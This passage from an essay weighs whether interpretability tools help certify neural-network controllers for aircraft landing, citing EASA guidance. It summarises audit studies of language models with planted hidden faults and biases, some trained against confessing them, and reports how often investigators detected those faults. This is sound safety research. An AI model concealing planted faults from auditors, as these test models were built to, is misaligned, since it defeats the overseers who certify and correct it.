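| Conversation, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many replies whose opening words the investigator chose | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

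The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that use its internals helped with one group, the models that had learned their fault from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. They raised the average success rate for this group from 40.2% to 46.9%. These tools made little difference for models that had learned their fault from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders hardly helped with any group.

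When a tool doesn't help, the investigator is partly responsible. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could uncover relevant evidence without improving the audit, because the investigator used it too little, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from the evidence. A human expert might do better, but a certification authority would still have to judge a tool by what people achieve with it.

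The good results from outside testing may not carry over to controllers. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 language models with planted clinical biases. Investigators without internal tools did better on models that more readily stated their bias in words, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The landing network can't state anything, so an investigator without access to its weights can only test it on different readings. Looking inside might therefore help more with a controller than with a language model, though these experiments didn't test that.

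### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Planted faults may also be easier to see inside a model than natural ones, because brief, narrow training can leave distinctive traces. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Would this change your answer?* by studying odd behaviour that models had picked up in normal training.

When the language model Gemma-3-27B explained a short program, it said in 26 of 30 attempts that the function randomNum returned values from 2 to 9. The true range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. The familiar names had apparently misled it. An AI investigator found this explanation by editing prompts and counting the results, without looking at the model's internals.

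The researchers used many such edits to build a prediction test. A second AI system, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less. In some runs, the predictor could also make up to five requests to one of three tools that read the model's activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described the activations in ordinary language.

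None of the three tools improved predictions for either of the two main models. The result was the same with predictors from two other companies, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The tools sometimes helped, for example by revealing an association the model had memorised, but at other times they misled the predictors, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever how they were connected. One tool's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

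This is the strongest evidence against the predictive value of current tools because it measures prediction directly, but it has two important limits. First, Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not change them, since anyone who could change them could nearly run the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. That rule is fair for the test, but it excludes the interventions that mechanistic researchers rely on most. Second, the behaviours were common ones that a simple edit could switch on or off, while a certification authority is more worried about failures that almost never occur.

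*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, by contrast, made successful predictions using a model's internal activity. Internal measurements can evidently contain information about new conditions, even if today's general-purpose tools often fail to extract it.

### What EASA asks for engineers and for pilots

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, at a suitable time and level of detail. Its concept paper distinguishes two audiences for this information.

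*Development and post-operational explainability* is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. It should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviour. EASA lists saliency maps only as examples of possible methods, mostly for systems that work with images. It also wants the system to indicate its confidence, monitor whether its inputs and outputs stay within their limits, and record enough data to reconstruct an accident, none of which requires engineers to understand the network's weights.

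*Operational explainability* is for pilots, air traffic controllers and other users, who need explanations they can act on, such as the goal of an action or the weather data behind a recommendation. For instance, a pilot would need to know before the system lowered the undercarriage, because that changes how the aircraft flies. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision as it happens. Pilots would then rely on their training on the system and get any explanation afterwards.

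| Kind of explanation | For engineers and investigators | For pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | Can suggest which inputs affected one output, but can't rule out unintended behaviour | Could show what a camera system responded to, if there is time to look |
| Readable models | The best fit, if the model is small and performs well enough | Can provide a short, accurate reason |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Could in principle reveal bias and unintended behaviour, but is not yet dependable | Too detailed unless someone translates it |

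None of the three helps the pilots much in the last seconds of a landing, so the case for explaining the landing network depends almost entirely on what engineers can do with the explanation beforehand.

EASA does not expect explanations alone to be sufficient for a safety case. It treats learning assurance as a prerequisite and calls explainability impractical without it, although it accepts that learning assurance may leave complex networks insufficiently transparent. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) were similarly cautious in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean that aimed, among other things, to identify the gaps in learning assurance that explanation techniques could fill, "if any". The concept paper also notes that strict safety standards are pushing some manufacturers back towards knowledge-based systems, and EASA's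 proposed third issue (2026) covers symbolic AI.

### Two ways to read the evidence

On the optimistic reading, even a partial explanation is useful because it rules out rivals such as the distance rule. Suppose engineers can think of 20 hidden rules that would fit the record, one of which is true, but can test only five. Choosing at random would give them a 25% chance of testing the true one. An internal analysis that put the true rule in the top five 60% of the time would more than double that chance, although it would miss it the other 40% of the time.

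On the pessimistic reading, explanations mainly make people feel better informed. An audit that finds nothing is only limited reassurance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault, and investigators never report a fault that isn't there. If they find real faults 35.5% of the time, as they did in AuditBench with conversation alone, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to 6.7%. With the best tool, which had a 58% detection rate, it falls to 4.5%. For the models on which internal tools helped, detection improved from 40.2% to 46.9%, which lowers the chance of a fault after a clean result only from 6.2% to 5.6%. An authority told that investigators looked inside and found nothing might lower its estimate much further than these figures justify.

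Readable models can mislead people too. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in 2021, about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Certification requires people both to understand what a model will do and to recognise when it is wrong, which are different skills.

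The evidence on general-purpose tools for looking inside large language models currently better supports the pessimistic view. That view seems too pessimistic for small controllers, where engineers can change each input or internal value and observe the effect. But exhaustive testing and formal verification also work best on small controllers, so an explanation adds less. An explanation would add the most for large networks that process camera images, but methods for looking inside a network are least reliable there.

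### An experiment that could decide between them

A suitable experiment would combine the prediction test of Karvonen and colleagues with the randomised weights of Adebayo and colleagues. Researchers would train several hundred landing networks on ordinary but incomplete data, with some datasets lacking slopes, some lacking wet runways, and some including only one type of altimeter. Any faults would arise from training rather than being planted. A separate team would then run each network through a very large set of simulated conditions to find out where it fails, and keep the results secret.

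Three groups of engineers would examine the networks, with the same amount of time and the same number of simulated landings. The first group would get only the network's record and the simulator. The second would also get the weights and an internal analysis. The third would get an analysis that looked just as convincing but came from a different network. Each engineer would name ten conditions in which the network might fail and give a probability for each.

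If the engineers with the genuine analysis correctly predicted more failures than both other groups, explanations would have predictive value. If the genuine and the false analysis raised engineers' confidence equally and neither improved their predictions, the pessimists would be right. The researchers would need about 390 networks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 40% to 50% in the share of networks with a correctly predicted failure, at the usual 5% significance level. AI investigators could do much of the work, as they did in AuditBench, and human engineers could repeat a sample of it.

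The researchers should also give some of the test-only engineers ten times as many simulated landings. If those engineers then did as well as the ones given the explanation, the explanation would have saved computing time but revealed nothing that testing could not. An explanation would be much more valuable if it pointed to a condition missing from the engineers' simulator. To test whether it could, the secret simulations would have to include some conditions that the engineers' simulator could not produce, such as old tyre marks for a camera network.
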